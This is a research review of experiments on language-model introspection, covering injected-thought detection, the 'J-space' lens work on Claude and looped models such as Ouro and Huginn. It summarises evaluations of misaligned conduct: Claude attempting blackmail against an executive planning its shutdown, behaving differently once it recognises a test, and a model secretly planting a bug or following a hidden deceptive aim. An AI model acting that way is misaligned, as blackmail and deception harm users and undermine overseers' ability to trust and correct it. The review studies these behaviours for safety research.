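In some small models, the apparent detection of injected thoughts is entirely a bias towards answering yes. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that injections made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer yes when asked whether it had detected a thought, and by the same amount when asked whether humans can breathe underwater. Larger models generally pass this check, though Lederman and Mahowald found a subtler bias with questions closer to the original. At one setting, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers where the method worked best, it answered yes to the real question more often than to these control questions. At many other layers, it was as likely to answer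 yes when asked whether a different model had received an injection as when asked about itself. Zou's test avoids this problem because a bias towards yes doesn't help a model choose among ten words.

Singh and colleagues think models may be detecting only that something is odd. They added a condition in which nothing was injected, but the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported this as an injected thought. When the researchers let them choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two manipulations apart. Lindsey's design can't rule out that models detect only oddness, because it compares injected runs only with normal ones.

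The detector doesn't respond equally to every disturbance. In Lindsey's experiments, random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then Opus 4.1 detected only 9 out of 100. In Zou's, random vectors of the same size as the concept vectors left accuracy below chance. The models appear sensitive to changes along meaningful directions. But Singh's prompts presumably changed the models' states along such directions too, so this doesn't answer the objection.

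Zou and colleagues deny that an anomaly detector is an alternative to introspection. They count a report as introspective access if it depends on an internal change, doesn't go through written text and isn't just the change translated into words. This seems right for monitoring. Someone who notices that she can't concentrate has learned something about her own state, even if she can't tell whether the cause is worry or too much coffee. Singh and colleagues themselves accept that a real monitor might not know where a state came from. A rule such as "report an alteration whenever activity exceeds a threshold" wouldn't meet their stronger demand that a model represent its state *as* its own, but it would be a very simple kind of monitoring, like that of the overheating laptop.

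Some injections may also be too easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered one of nine sentences inside OLMo 3 32B and trained a probe to identify it from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. Before any training, when the network's weights were random, the probe was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Early in training, the probe reached 98% while the model's own answers were still at chance. After the first main phase of training and its extensions, but before any training as an assistant, the model answered correctly 90% of the time.

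So an injection leaves a trace that spreads through the network whether or not the network has learned anything, and a model may find this trace without any general ability to inspect itself. The result also qualifies what Macar and colleagues found about later training. A model can learn to locate a change from text prediction alone, perhaps because the question assumes there is one. Preference training may mainly teach the model to answer "no" reliably when nothing has happened.

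The setting is also artificial, since nobody injects vectors into a model during ordinary use. Lindsey told VentureBeat that the experiments were "kind of on hard mode", because models had never encountered anything like them in training. That could make the models' abilities look worse than they are, but success could equally be weak evidence that models can detect the states that arise when they answer a normal question. The forced-word experiment is the most natural of the four, because users do write words into a model's replies. A model that can detect this is harder to manipulate.

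Detection may become much less reliable in a slightly more realistic setting. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that accept images. When asked about injected thoughts while shown a plain grey image, Gemma 3 27B detected and named 35% of injected concepts without claiming to see them, with 3 false alarms in 972 runs. When asked only for the first word that came to mind, it produced the injected concept 3% of the time, so the question about injected thoughts made a difference. But when the image showed an unrelated object, the detection rate fell from 35% to 3%. Doubling the injection's strength made Gemma report the concept as something in the grey image about half the time. None of the other five models clearly named injected concepts more often than the injection's direct effect on word choice would explain.

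All these experiments used models released before the second half of 2026. Injection requires access to a model's internal states, so outsiders can't try it on the leading commercial systems. In *LLM Introspection*, published in December, Shiller (2026) repeated many of the experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the evidence "fairly messy" and argues that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection in open models. He thinks companies with access to stronger models now have to show that theirs are different. Lindsey's controls are the best evidence available about Claude, but nobody outside Anthropic has been able to repeat them on the same models.

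### How the signal reaches the answer

VentureBeat explained Lindsey's "hard mode" remark partly by saying that all the introspection had to happen in a single forward pass. The decision to say yes could happen in one pass, but a full reply takes many, and later passes can use the key-value cache. The experiments differ in how much they depend on this cache.

| Experiment | Where the researchers planted the state | How it could reach the answer |
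|---|---|---|
| Macar and colleagues | Layer 37 of 62 | Mostly upwards through the feedforward networks of later layers |
| Singh and colleagues | The words of the final question | Upwards at the last word, with help from the cache for the words before it |
| Zou and colleagues | One of ten earlier words | From the earlier position to the last one, through attention |
| Rivera | The last token of the prompt | Through the cache |
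| *Latent Introspection* | An earlier turn of the conversation | Through the cache |
| Lindsey's forced word | Before the forced word | Through the cache |

Rivera's model depends on the cache because of how he worded its answers. They began with either "I detect" or "I do not detect", so the first word was the same whether or not he injected a vector. He was no longer adding the vector by the time the model chose the second word. That choice, and the concept's name a few words later, had to depend on what the upper layers had stored in the cache at the last token of the prompt.

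These results contradict the strictest version of the loop view, which holds that a network without internal loops can't monitor itself at all. The open models in the table have no feedback from higher layers to lower ones. Written reasoning can't have supplied the loop, because Zou's and Pearson-Vogel's teams measured the answer before the model had written anything of its own. Someone could still defend the view by setting a stricter standard for monitoring, as Singh and colleagues do, but would then have to explain why a loop would allow a network to meet it. The results don't show whether a network without loops could evaluate its reasons, or achieve the "complete introspection" that Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe.

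The one-way wiring still seems to limit what a model can detect. In Gemma, the evidence carriers and gates are all above the layer of the injection. In Qwen2.5-Coder, Pearson-Vogel's team injected concepts at layers 21 to 42, and signs of detection appeared only from about layer 48. When Lindsey injected concepts very late in Claude, the model sometimes mentioned them without recognising that anything had been injected, or recognised it only after writing the word. Similarly, if a postcode tipped a loan decision in the last few layers, the model could fail to recognise its influence, or recognise it only after writing the decision.

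## Are the concepts a model can report the ones it reasons with?

A model that can detect an injected concept may still be unable to say why it gave an answer. It might not have access to the states that produced the answer, just as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were unaware that position had affected their choices. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, including Jack Lindsey, published a study of this problem, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They first identified the concepts that Claude was ready to say, then tested whether it also used them to work out its answers.

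### Finding the words a model is ready to say

Suppose you raise one number in a model's internal state at layer 40 by 0.01, and a certain number in its state after the last layer rises by 0.02. In a different text, the same change raises that final number by 0.04. The effect is 2 per unit in the first text and 4 in the second, so the average is 3. If you do this for every pair of numbers, you get a square grid of average effects. Gurnee and colleagues calculated such a grid, J, for each layer l:

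J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Here h(l, t) is the internal state at layer l and token position t, and t′ is the same position or any later one. The fraction, called a *Jacobian*, measures how much the final state changes per unit of a very small change at layer l. They averaged it over positions and over 1,000 passages of ordinary text. Because t′ can be a later position, the grid covers what the model might say later as well as its next token.

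The *Jacobian lens* reads an internal state by multiplying it by J(l) and then converting the result into token scores the same way the model converts its final state. It produces a ranked list of tokens that the state would, on average, make the model more likely to write.

The averaging separates a concept from how a particular sentence uses it. When Claude continues "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a state that represents a spider makes Claude more likely to write "8". In most other texts, the same state would make it more likely to write "spider", and the averaging preserves this general tendency. For this prompt, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

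The lens assigns each token a direction in the model's internal states. The vocabulary has more tokens than a state has numbers, so you could build practically any state from enough of these directions. But only about 25 are noticeably active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of states you can build by adding up a few directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of the model's internal states accounts for at most a tenth of their variance. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, cautions that this figure doesn't measure a share of the model's dimensions or an amount of information.

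Twenty-five directions represent fewer than 25 separate thoughts. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words it had read so far, and one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 words from one category, such as animals, the lens showed nearly all of them by the time it had read the first few, apparently because it was representing the category.

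### Changing a concept and watching the answer

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". They replaced the soccer direction in the internal states with an equal amount of the rugby direction and changed nothing else. Claude then named rugby.

The lens selects these directions for their effect on speech, so finding that effect isn't surprising. For a fairer test, the researchers made concept vectors without the lens, using the method Lindsey used for his injections. They split each vector into its J-space part, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and the remainder, then scaled the two parts to the same strength. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. When they also stopped later layers from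 reintroducing the concept into the J-space, swapping the remainder had no effect. So most of what Claude represents about rugby can influence its report only through this small part.

The same method works on unspoken steps in reasoning. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer matching the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the numbers directly. If the "ant" direction worked simply by containing some of the "6" direction, both swaps should have worked at the same layers. As before, swapping the J-space part had the larger effect, changing the answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder, or 6% when the remainder couldn't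 re-enter the J-space.

A single concept can also serve several purposes. After the researchers replaced "France" with "China", Claude gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Over a wider range of facts, though, swaps at normal strength worked in only 76 of 192 trials. They worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers. The researchers can't yet say whether Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in a way the lens misses.

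Claude can represent a concept internally while writing about something else, as it did when it worked out 3² − 2 silently. When it was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens's top words included "orange", "thinking" and "imagery". Much of this is priming, because just mentioning the topic had almost the same effect. Prompts that called the topic irrelevant are better evidence of control, because they reduced its presence well below the level for a bare mention. Telling Claude not to think about the topic hardly reduced its presence.

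Another instruction was to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python. "Python" became active in the J-space, but the rest of Claude's representation of the code stayed almost the same. This could be a problem for reason evaluation, because a model reconsidering a loan application without the postcode has to suppose that the postcode isn't there, and its other processing might keep using it.

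### Writing Spanish while reporting French

The lens also shows where a model's reports and actions differ. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude four tasks using Spanish passages that never named their language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
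| Continue the passage | Continues in Spanish | Continues in Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence inserted changes language | Yes | Yes |

The pattern held across eight passages, with few exceptions. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often during all four tasks, so finding a concept there doesn't show that the model is using it for the task.

After the swap, Claude would write Spanish when asked to continue the text but say "French" when asked to name the language. Its report would mislead anyone who used it to explain the writing, much as the patient's story about the chicken shed would have misled Gazzaniga if he had believed it.

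A similar division exists without any swap. To break lines at a regular width, Claude has to track how many characters it has written, but the lens shows no such count while Claude continues a passage. When someone asks how long a line is, numbers appear in the lens and Claude answers, say, 46. If the researchers replace numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties, Claude answers 65 but still breaks its lines in the same place. Its report is normally correct because reporting the length and breaking the line draw on the same underlying information. But the two tasks rely on different internal states, so a fault in either state could make them disagree without Claude noticing.

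If training had rewarded a model for thousands of loan decisions that depended on postcodes, the postcode's influence might become as automatic as a line break. Gurnee and colleagues similarly warn that harmful behaviour might bypass the J-space once training had reinforced it enough. If a user then asked the model about postcodes, its answer might be an inference about what usually affects loans.

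To test what the J-space does in general, the researchers removed its ten most active directions at every token, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for any tokens Claude was about to write. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Claude could still classify the mood of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. The affected and unaffected abilities don't separate perfectly, since *J-Space* reports that stronger removals, or removals in later layers, can also make the output incoherent.

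Claude's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered at once, presumably because intermediate results that are written down don't have to stay in the J-space.

Removing J-space directions also made Claude describe both its own experiences and other people's in a flat, mechanical way. The J-space therefore seems to supply material for describing minds in general, so Claude could use it to describe itself eloquently without any special knowledge of itself.

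In one test, the concept Claude reported was closer to a real reason for its behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive who was planning to shut it down. It attempted no blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them its written reasoning identified the situation as a test. After the researchers removed directions such as "fake" and "fictional", it called the situation a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. So the suspicion it had reported did influence its behavior. But it still refused in the other 167 runs, usually on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. The suspicion therefore explained only part of its good behavior, and in most runs it would probably have behaved well anyway.

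### Training on a reflection that nobody asks for

If Claude reasons silently with concepts it is ready to say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a method they call *counterfactual reflection training*. They stopped Haiku 4.5 partway through each of 10,000 tasks and added a question, such as whether there were principles it should be thinking about. To produce a good reply, they gave the same model 20 principles from the constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, and had it write a few paragraphs about the task. They then trained the model to write those paragraphs without seeing the principles. They didn't train it on how to carry out the tasks.

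The researchers then tested the model without interrupting it. In one test, the model took over from an agent that had failed to find a software bug and secretly planted one, and a user asked for a progress summary. In the other, its instructions gave it a professional role with a hidden aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. Another model graded its replies from 0 (open about the deception) to 1 (fully deceptive). The researchers repeated both tests after removing ethics-related directions from the J-space, 176 for the first test and 63 for the second.

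| Average score | Planted bug | Deceptive role |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Before training, ethical concepts removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After training, ethical concepts removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

In the planted-bug test, removing the concepts shrank the gap between the two models from 0.18 to 0.03, so most of the improvement depended on them. In the deceptive-role test, removing them made both models more deceptive, but the gap shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. About three-quarters of that benefit must have come from concepts missing from the researchers' list or from changes the lens doesn't detect.

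The trained model does change course, and in the planted-bug test it admits what happened, which is part of what Rousse means by accounting to others. But the experiment shows only that concepts such as "honest" and "ethical" helped produce the admission. Someone who has just read a notice about honesty may admit a mistake without asking herself why she had been about to hide it. A shared format for speech and thought would explain the result just as well. On that explanation, the training made ethical words easier to say in these situations, and the decisions changed too because the same representations feed into them.

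Reason evaluation requires judging the particular consideration that influenced the model's decision. The loan model would provide better evidence of this if the concept "unfair" became active when the postcode had affected its decision and stayed inactive otherwise. Researchers could then remove "unfair" and check whether the model went back to refusing the applicant.

Another of their experiments suggests that a model can register an objection without acting on it. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between aims such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then began its reply with the option it liked less. The word "BUT", in capitals, became much more active in the J-space than when they wrote in its preferred option. Yet in 88% of cases Claude went on to argue for the option they had written. Similarly, people's pupils widened at swapped photographs even when they didn't mention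 the swap. When the researchers wrote in a factual error or a choice that made no sense for the person described, Claude argued for it only 3% of the time. Claude can evidently reject words written for it, so perhaps its preferences between the aims were too weak to be worth defending.

### Availability and self-monitoring

Dehaene and Naccache distinguish two abilities. *Global availability* is the ability to select a piece of information and use it for whatever the task requires. *Self-monitoring* is the ability to gather information about oneself, such as one's errors and the limits of one's knowledge, and reason with it. "Spider" is globally available to Claude in the web question, but it is information about an animal. To report its reasons, Claude would also have to represent "spider" as the step that led it to answer 8.

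Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-space as clear evidence of global availability and as preliminary evidence of self-monitoring. The two may arise at different stages of training. A version of Claude that had only learned to predict text already had a J-space, but it showed far fewer signs of monitoring than the version with assistant training. Both versions were told not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while copying a sentence, and both usually failed. In the version with assistant training, words beginning with "fail" appeared in the lens in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the earlier version. Neither appeared in either version when the instruction was to think about the bridge.

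Claude seems to notice its own lapse, but the words could also be a response to the prohibition itself. Gurnee and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled this out. The forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare with the failures.

Dehaene and Naccache propose further tests that researchers use on people and patients. One test repeats a sequence such as AAAAB. After four As, the local pattern suggests another A, and predicting the B requires grasping the whole sequence. Even people who are asleep or in a coma register the local pattern, but registering the global pattern seems to require consciousness. Another test is *trace conditioning*. People can unconsciously learn that one signal goes with another if the two overlap, but not if a second or two separates them. Lindsey suggested a version for Claude in which a sequence that starts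 with "violin" always ends with "river", with other words in between. In preliminary results, removing the J-space impaired Claude's prediction of the last word when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent.

Their third proposal contrasts control with habit. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a sentence about croissants and the Louvre and asked it to name either the country described or a different one. Removing "France" from the early layers of the J-space hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when it had to name a different country. Claude apparently needs the concept in those layers to suppress the obvious answer. Changing course in reason evaluation would require similar restraint.

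The proposal to look for confidence and error detection in the J-space bears most directly on reflection. As the cases in the previous section suggest, researchers could check whether a sign of error appears only when Claude has made an error, and whether removing that sign stops Claude from correcting itself.

### Depth in place of loops

Gurnee and colleagues concede that a transformer lacks loops like those that sustain the brain's workspace. Instead, a small group of attention heads is responsible for much of the transfer of J-space concepts from one token to later ones. When the researchers switched off 1% of the heads in the relevant layers, chosen for how well they copy J-space directions, Claude's reports of injected concepts fell from 54% of trials to 9%. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce these reports.

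They also think that layers can stand in for a loop, but only for a limited number of steps. In their arithmetic example, Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. 21 reached the top of the lens about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the last few layers. A fourth operation that depended on the result would have had almost no layers left, unless the model had learned to start earlier or combine some steps.

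Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the research, suggests that built-in loops may not be strictly necessary for the functions people associate with conscious access. The swaps support this for global availability over a few steps. They provide less evidence about reflection, which could take many more steps than working out how many legs a spider has.

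### A workspace or a collection of concepts

Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and colleagues question how unified the J-space is, in a commentary that Anthropic invited for its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They see strong evidence that Claude has some concepts it can both report and reason with. But they say these concepts might not form a single stream, in which concepts compete for limited room and later ones follow from earlier ones. A global workspace in the full sense would also have to connect specialised modules, which Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found. Whether there is a single stream matters for reflection, because a model has to bring a reason and its judgement of that reason together.

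The lens can't easily show whether a model reasons with the concepts it can report, because it produces a list of words without the relations between them. If it showed "postcode", "risk" and "refuse" during a loan decision, the postcode might have led to the refusal, or the model might have represented it as something to ignore. To find out, researchers would have to change "postcode" and see whether the decision changed. The lens also covers only concepts that fit into a single token, so "blackmail" shows up as "black". Gurnee and colleagues have built versions that can read longer words and phrases, but one requires a list of words in advance and the other requires training two more models.

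*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* reaches a similar conclusion. It says that the lens finds something significant but gives imperfect access to whatever space the model uses, and that the model doesn't always use that space. It takes no strong position on the comparison with a global workspace. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, has reproduced some of the findings on an open model, so the evidence for those findings doesn't come only from Anthropic.

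A more hostile reply, *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way of tracking consciousness. Even if that is right, the narrower claims about reporting and reasoning are falsifiable, because they predict a particular answer for each swap. For number swaps at normal strength, that prediction failed every time.

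## Do looped models know their own states better?

Looped models provide the most direct test of whether loops help a network know its own states, because researchers can run the same layers once, four times or eight times and compare the results. An unrolled copy of a looped model could report everything the original can, but a model that reuses its layers in training might learn to monitor itself better. Only experiments can show whether it does, and nearly all the evidence comes from two small open models, Ouro and Huginn.

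### Ouro and Huginn

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, which repeats its entire stack of layers. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, which repeats only a core of four layers between two input layers and two output layers. With 32 rounds, Huginn applies 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers to each token.

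| | Ouro (larger version) | Huginn |
|---|---|---|
| Learned numbers | 2.6 billion | 3.5 billion |
| Repeated layers | All 48 | 4 of 8 |
| Rounds | 4 | Variable, about 32 on average in training |
| Input enters again in each round | No | Yes |
| Predictions scored in training | After every loop | Only after the last round |

The last row matters most for self-knowledge. Ouro converts its internal state into scores for the next token after each of its four loops, and its training rewards good predictions every time. The state at the end of a loop therefore has to serve both as an answer and as the starting point for the next loop. Huginn's training doesn't directly require its intermediate states to serve as answers.

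Ouro also has an *exit gate*, a small component that reads the state after each loop and estimates the chance that the model should stop there. Suppose it gives a 0.1 chance of stopping after the first loop, 0.3 after the second if the model gets that far, and 0.5 after the third on the same condition. The overall chances of stopping at each loop are then 0.1, 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.315, and the remaining 0.315 goes to the fourth. The model adds these up and stops when the total reaches a threshold the user sets. With a threshold of 0.5, it would stop after the third loop, where the total is 0.685.

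Zhu and colleagues trained the gate on whether one more loop had improved the prediction. The gate therefore tracks a fact about the model's current state, and the system acts on the gate's output, which is enough to meet Kammerer and Frankish's lightweight definition of introspection. But that output goes only to the stopping rule, so the model can't use it to describe its state in words. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) points out that Ouro's released code runs all four loops anyway and picks a state afterwards.

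The gate may also detect little that a simpler rule would miss. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) compared it with rules that stop the loop when the model is confident enough or when its state has nearly stopped changing. Such rules did about as well on several standard tests. Zhu's team had found that the gate did best on a test of general knowledge, but according to *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026), a rule based on changes in the state came within one or two percentage points of it.

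### Checking answers with more loops

A probe can often detect from a model's internal states that an answer is wrong even though the model labels it correct when asked. In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) hoped that extra loops would let a model express more of this information in words. They ran Ouro with one to eight loops and asked it to judge whether solutions to maths problems were correct and whether replies to users were safe. They also trained probes to make the same judgements from Ouro's internal state at a layer 80% of the way up the stack.

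Ouro's judgements generally became more accurate with more loops, while the probes slowly became less accurate. The gap between them therefore narrowed partly because the probes got worse. Chen and colleagues suggest that looping may blur the information in the internal states. It could also be moving the information into a form that a simple probe can't read.

A much larger model, Qwen3 235B, wrote the maths solutions used in what they call self-verification. The result therefore shows that Ouro gets better at marking another model's work, which is evidence about its skill at maths, not its knowledge of its own states.

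Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, come closer to isolating the effect of loops. They fine-tuned one-loop and eight-loop versions of the smaller, 24-layer Ouro on the same multiple-choice training examples. Some test questions lacked the evidence needed to answer them. AUROC, here the chance that the model was more confident when the evidence was present than when it was missing, rose from 0.837 with one loop to 0.935 with eight. Overall accuracy rose from 58.6% to 72.0%.

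A model that becomes less confident when it lacks grounds for an answer is doing something close to monitoring, although the training explicitly rewarded this behavior. Loops aren't the only way to produce it, since an ordinary model with three times as many parameters scored 0.948. The looped model's confidence became more realistic up to the third loop, but after that the model became surer than its accuracy justified.

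The loops gave a clearer advantage on chains of dependent steps, as expected from the computational argument for loops. In one task, each person in a chain says whether the previous one is lying, and the model has to work out whether the last person is truthful. On chains of 9 to 16 steps, longer than any in training, the eight-loop model was right 72.6% of the time, while the larger ordinary model was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. So loops can help a model follow the kind of reasoning that reflection may need, but this result doesn't show that the model can examine its own reasoning.

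### Rebuilding a concept in every loop

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, examined what the loops do with a concept. They used the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee's team used to identify the concepts Claude was ready to say, and treated each run through a layer as a separate layer. Both looped models had a workspace in the functional sense. They held concepts they could put into words, and swapping these concepts could change their answers.

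In one test, Wang and Reid asked Ouro about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". In the first loop, the lens showed only words such as "footwear". "Italy" appeared in the second, third and fourth loops, but when Wang and Reid tried to trace it from the second loop into the third, they could not follow it across the boundary. At the end of each loop, Ouro converts its state into a form suited to predicting the next token, and the next loop then rebuilds the concept. Ouro doesn't receive the input again, so the information the third loop needs to rebuild "Italy" must still be in the state, in a form that the lens can't follow.

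In Huginn, a concept that appeared by the second or third round remained readable through all 16 rounds tested. This resembles a brain keeping a thought active, but it depends on the input, which enters again in every round. When Wang and Reid switched the input partway through to a prompt that differed by one word, Huginn gave the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the switch came at the twelfth round. The old answer faded within about two rounds. So Huginn was continually recomputing the concept and had very little memory of it. Dehaene and Naccache objected that transformers lack loops that sustain activity without outside stimulation, and Huginn's loop doesn't do this either.

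Huginn's rounds don't clearly replace written reasoning either. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found little evidence that Huginn worked through arithmetic in a structured series of hidden steps, though its methods couldn't rule this out. Huginn was also much more accurate on school maths problems when it wrote out its working.

Ouro's rebuilding can repair damage. When Wang and Reid removed a concept needed for the answer during the second loop only, all 42 answers that had been correct stayed correct. When they removed it in the second, third and fourth loops, 30 stayed correct. But removing ten directions from the state in the second loop alone left only 6 of the 42 correct. The model can repair damage without detecting it, just as someone who redoes a sum from the beginning can correct a slip without knowing she made one.

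The same tendency could work against reason evaluation. A looped model can send its conclusion that a postcode is a poor reason back to its lower layers and reconsider the loan application. But if each loop tends to rebuild the original answer from the application, the postcode's influence might come back too, though no one has tested this.

Zhu and colleagues offer some evidence that Ouro revises its answers between loops. They asked the smaller version whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs meant the same thing, and its answers after the second and fourth loops matched in only 36.1% of cases. They take this as a sign of faithful reasoning, because a model that was only justifying its first answer wouldn't change it. However, two sets of random yes-or-no guesses would agree about half the time. The lower rate suggests that the model favoured one answer after the second loop and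 the other after the fourth, which could happen without it re-evaluating any particular pair.

### Why a planted concept may need the last loop

Chen and colleagues also tested Ouro with Lindsey's method of injecting concepts. They injected each of 50 concepts in one loop at a time and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. With more loops, Ouro detected injections more often, especially those close to the last loop. But it became better at naming the concept only when the injection was in the last loop. If the model had been inspecting its own state throughout, concepts injected in earlier loops should have become easier to name too.

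Ouro's rebuilding might explain this result, although neither team tested the connection. The third loop wouldn't rebuild a concept planted in the second, because the concept has no basis in the text. If the concept is planted in the last loop, no later loop can discard it.

Wang and Reid's swap experiments provide partial support. They replaced a concept, such as a country, that Ouro was using to work out an answer, and counted how often the answer changed to match the replacement.

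| Loops with the swapped concept | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| Second only | 21% |
| Third only | 29% |
| Fourth only | 25% |
| Second, third and fourth | 38% |

When a swap in the second loop failed, the new answer had typically risen to seventh place among all possible tokens by the end of that loop. By the end of the fourth loop, it had fallen to 44th and the original answer was back in first place. This is consistent with later loops rebuilding the original answer.

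But rebuilding can't be the whole explanation, because then the fourth loop should have been the best place for a single swap, and it wasn't. By then the original answer already ranked first, and a late swap usually couldn't replace it. A question about injected thoughts has no settled answer to replace, so an injection in the last loop wouldn't face this obstacle. Researchers could test this by injecting the same concept in only the last loop and in all of the last three, and comparing how often the model names it.

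There is also a simpler explanation. In the larger Ouro, the injection in the last loop was only about ten layers from the output, so it may have pushed the model directly towards writing the concept's name. Lederman and Mahowald found that injections have this effect in ordinary models, even when the models seem to detect only that something is unusual.

### Saying a concept that the model didn't compute

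Wang and Reid ran two tests of whether models could report a concept. In the first, they replaced a concept the model had already computed and was about to say with a different one. Huginn ranked the new concept among its five most likely words in 124 of 126 trials (98%), compared with 80% for Ouro and 69% for Qwen3.6 27B, a model without loops.

In the second, they planted a concept that the model wasn't computing while it read the user's instruction, and asked it to name what it was thinking of. At the greatest strength, Ouro's most likely word was the planted concept 31% of the time. None of Huginn's 97 planted concepts ranked among its 100 most likely words at any strength, and Qwen's best result was 173rd place. The table shows where each model ranked "lightning" when that was the planted concept.

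| Injection strength | Ouro | Qwen3.6 27B | Huginn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,524th | 10,533rd | 15,969th |
| 1 | 622nd | 533rd | 3,935th |
| 4 | 31st | 218th | 3,422nd |
| 8 | 8th | 189th | 3,151st |

The injection did affect Huginn, but the word came nowhere near appearing in its reply. So a model can report its own computed concepts almost perfectly and still be unable to report a planted one, and looping alone doesn't provide that ability. Wang and Reid attribute Ouro's success to training that scores its predictions after every loop. They acknowledge that the two looped models also differ in other ways, including whether each loop receives the input again. Huginn repeatedly recomputes from the input, which could erase a concept that the input doesn't contain.

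This test is easier to pass than Lindsey's because the model didn't have to say that anything had been injected before naming the concept. An injection that only made the word more likely would therefore count as a success. Ouro's 31% shows that an injected concept can affect its output, but not that Ouro recognised the concept as a thought of its own. Qwen's failure doesn't show that loops are necessary either, because the larger Qwen model in Lederman and Mahowald's study sometimes named injected concepts correctly.

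### Predicting success from the first few words

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied whether a model's internal states early in its reasoning predict whether its answer will be right. The model was Ouro-RLTT, a version of Ouro trained further with reinforcement learning. It answered 599 logic puzzles, four times each. Each puzzle gave facts and rules, and the model had to judge whether a statement was true, false or unknown. A probe read the internal states from the first 48 tokens of each answer, and Kirin excluded answers that had stated a conclusion by then.

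The probe predicted which answers would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. The model's confidence in the tokens it had written gave 0.515, hardly better than chance.

The probe might just have recognised hard puzzles. To test this, Kirin used 1,164 new puzzles and combined token confidence with six facts about each puzzle, such as how many steps it required. This gave an AUROC of 0.681, almost the same as the 0.683 from internal states alone. Combining all of these with the internal states gave 0.734, but chance could explain the improvement. But difficulty can't explain a difference between two answers to the same puzzle. When one was right and the other wrong, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs.

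The visible text may explain that difference. A simple word-count classifier given only the prompt and the same 48 tokens chose correctly in 75% of those pairs. A small language model fine-tuned to read the text also did about as well as the probe. In most pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner than the right one, and the probe did well mainly in those cases. It may have detected these early conclusions, which an attentive reader could also notice in the text. On school maths problems and on another version of Ouro, the comparison within questions was too uncertain to show any effect.

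By the standard of privileged access, the internal states gave little or no clear advantage over the text. Looping also wasn't needed to read such information. In a separate task, Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers. The probes also worked on MiniCPM, an ordinary model, though less accurately than on Ouro-RLTT (54% against 63%).

Looping did make it possible to track how the information developed. On a smaller set of these answers, a probe at Ouro-RLTT's eighth layer picked one of the best answers 40% of the time in the first loop, 56% in the second and 63% in the third, compared with 28% for guessing. Chen and colleagues found that their probes got worse with more loops, but they read a layer near the top of the stack and ran Ouro for up to eight loops, twice as many as in its original training, so both results could be right.

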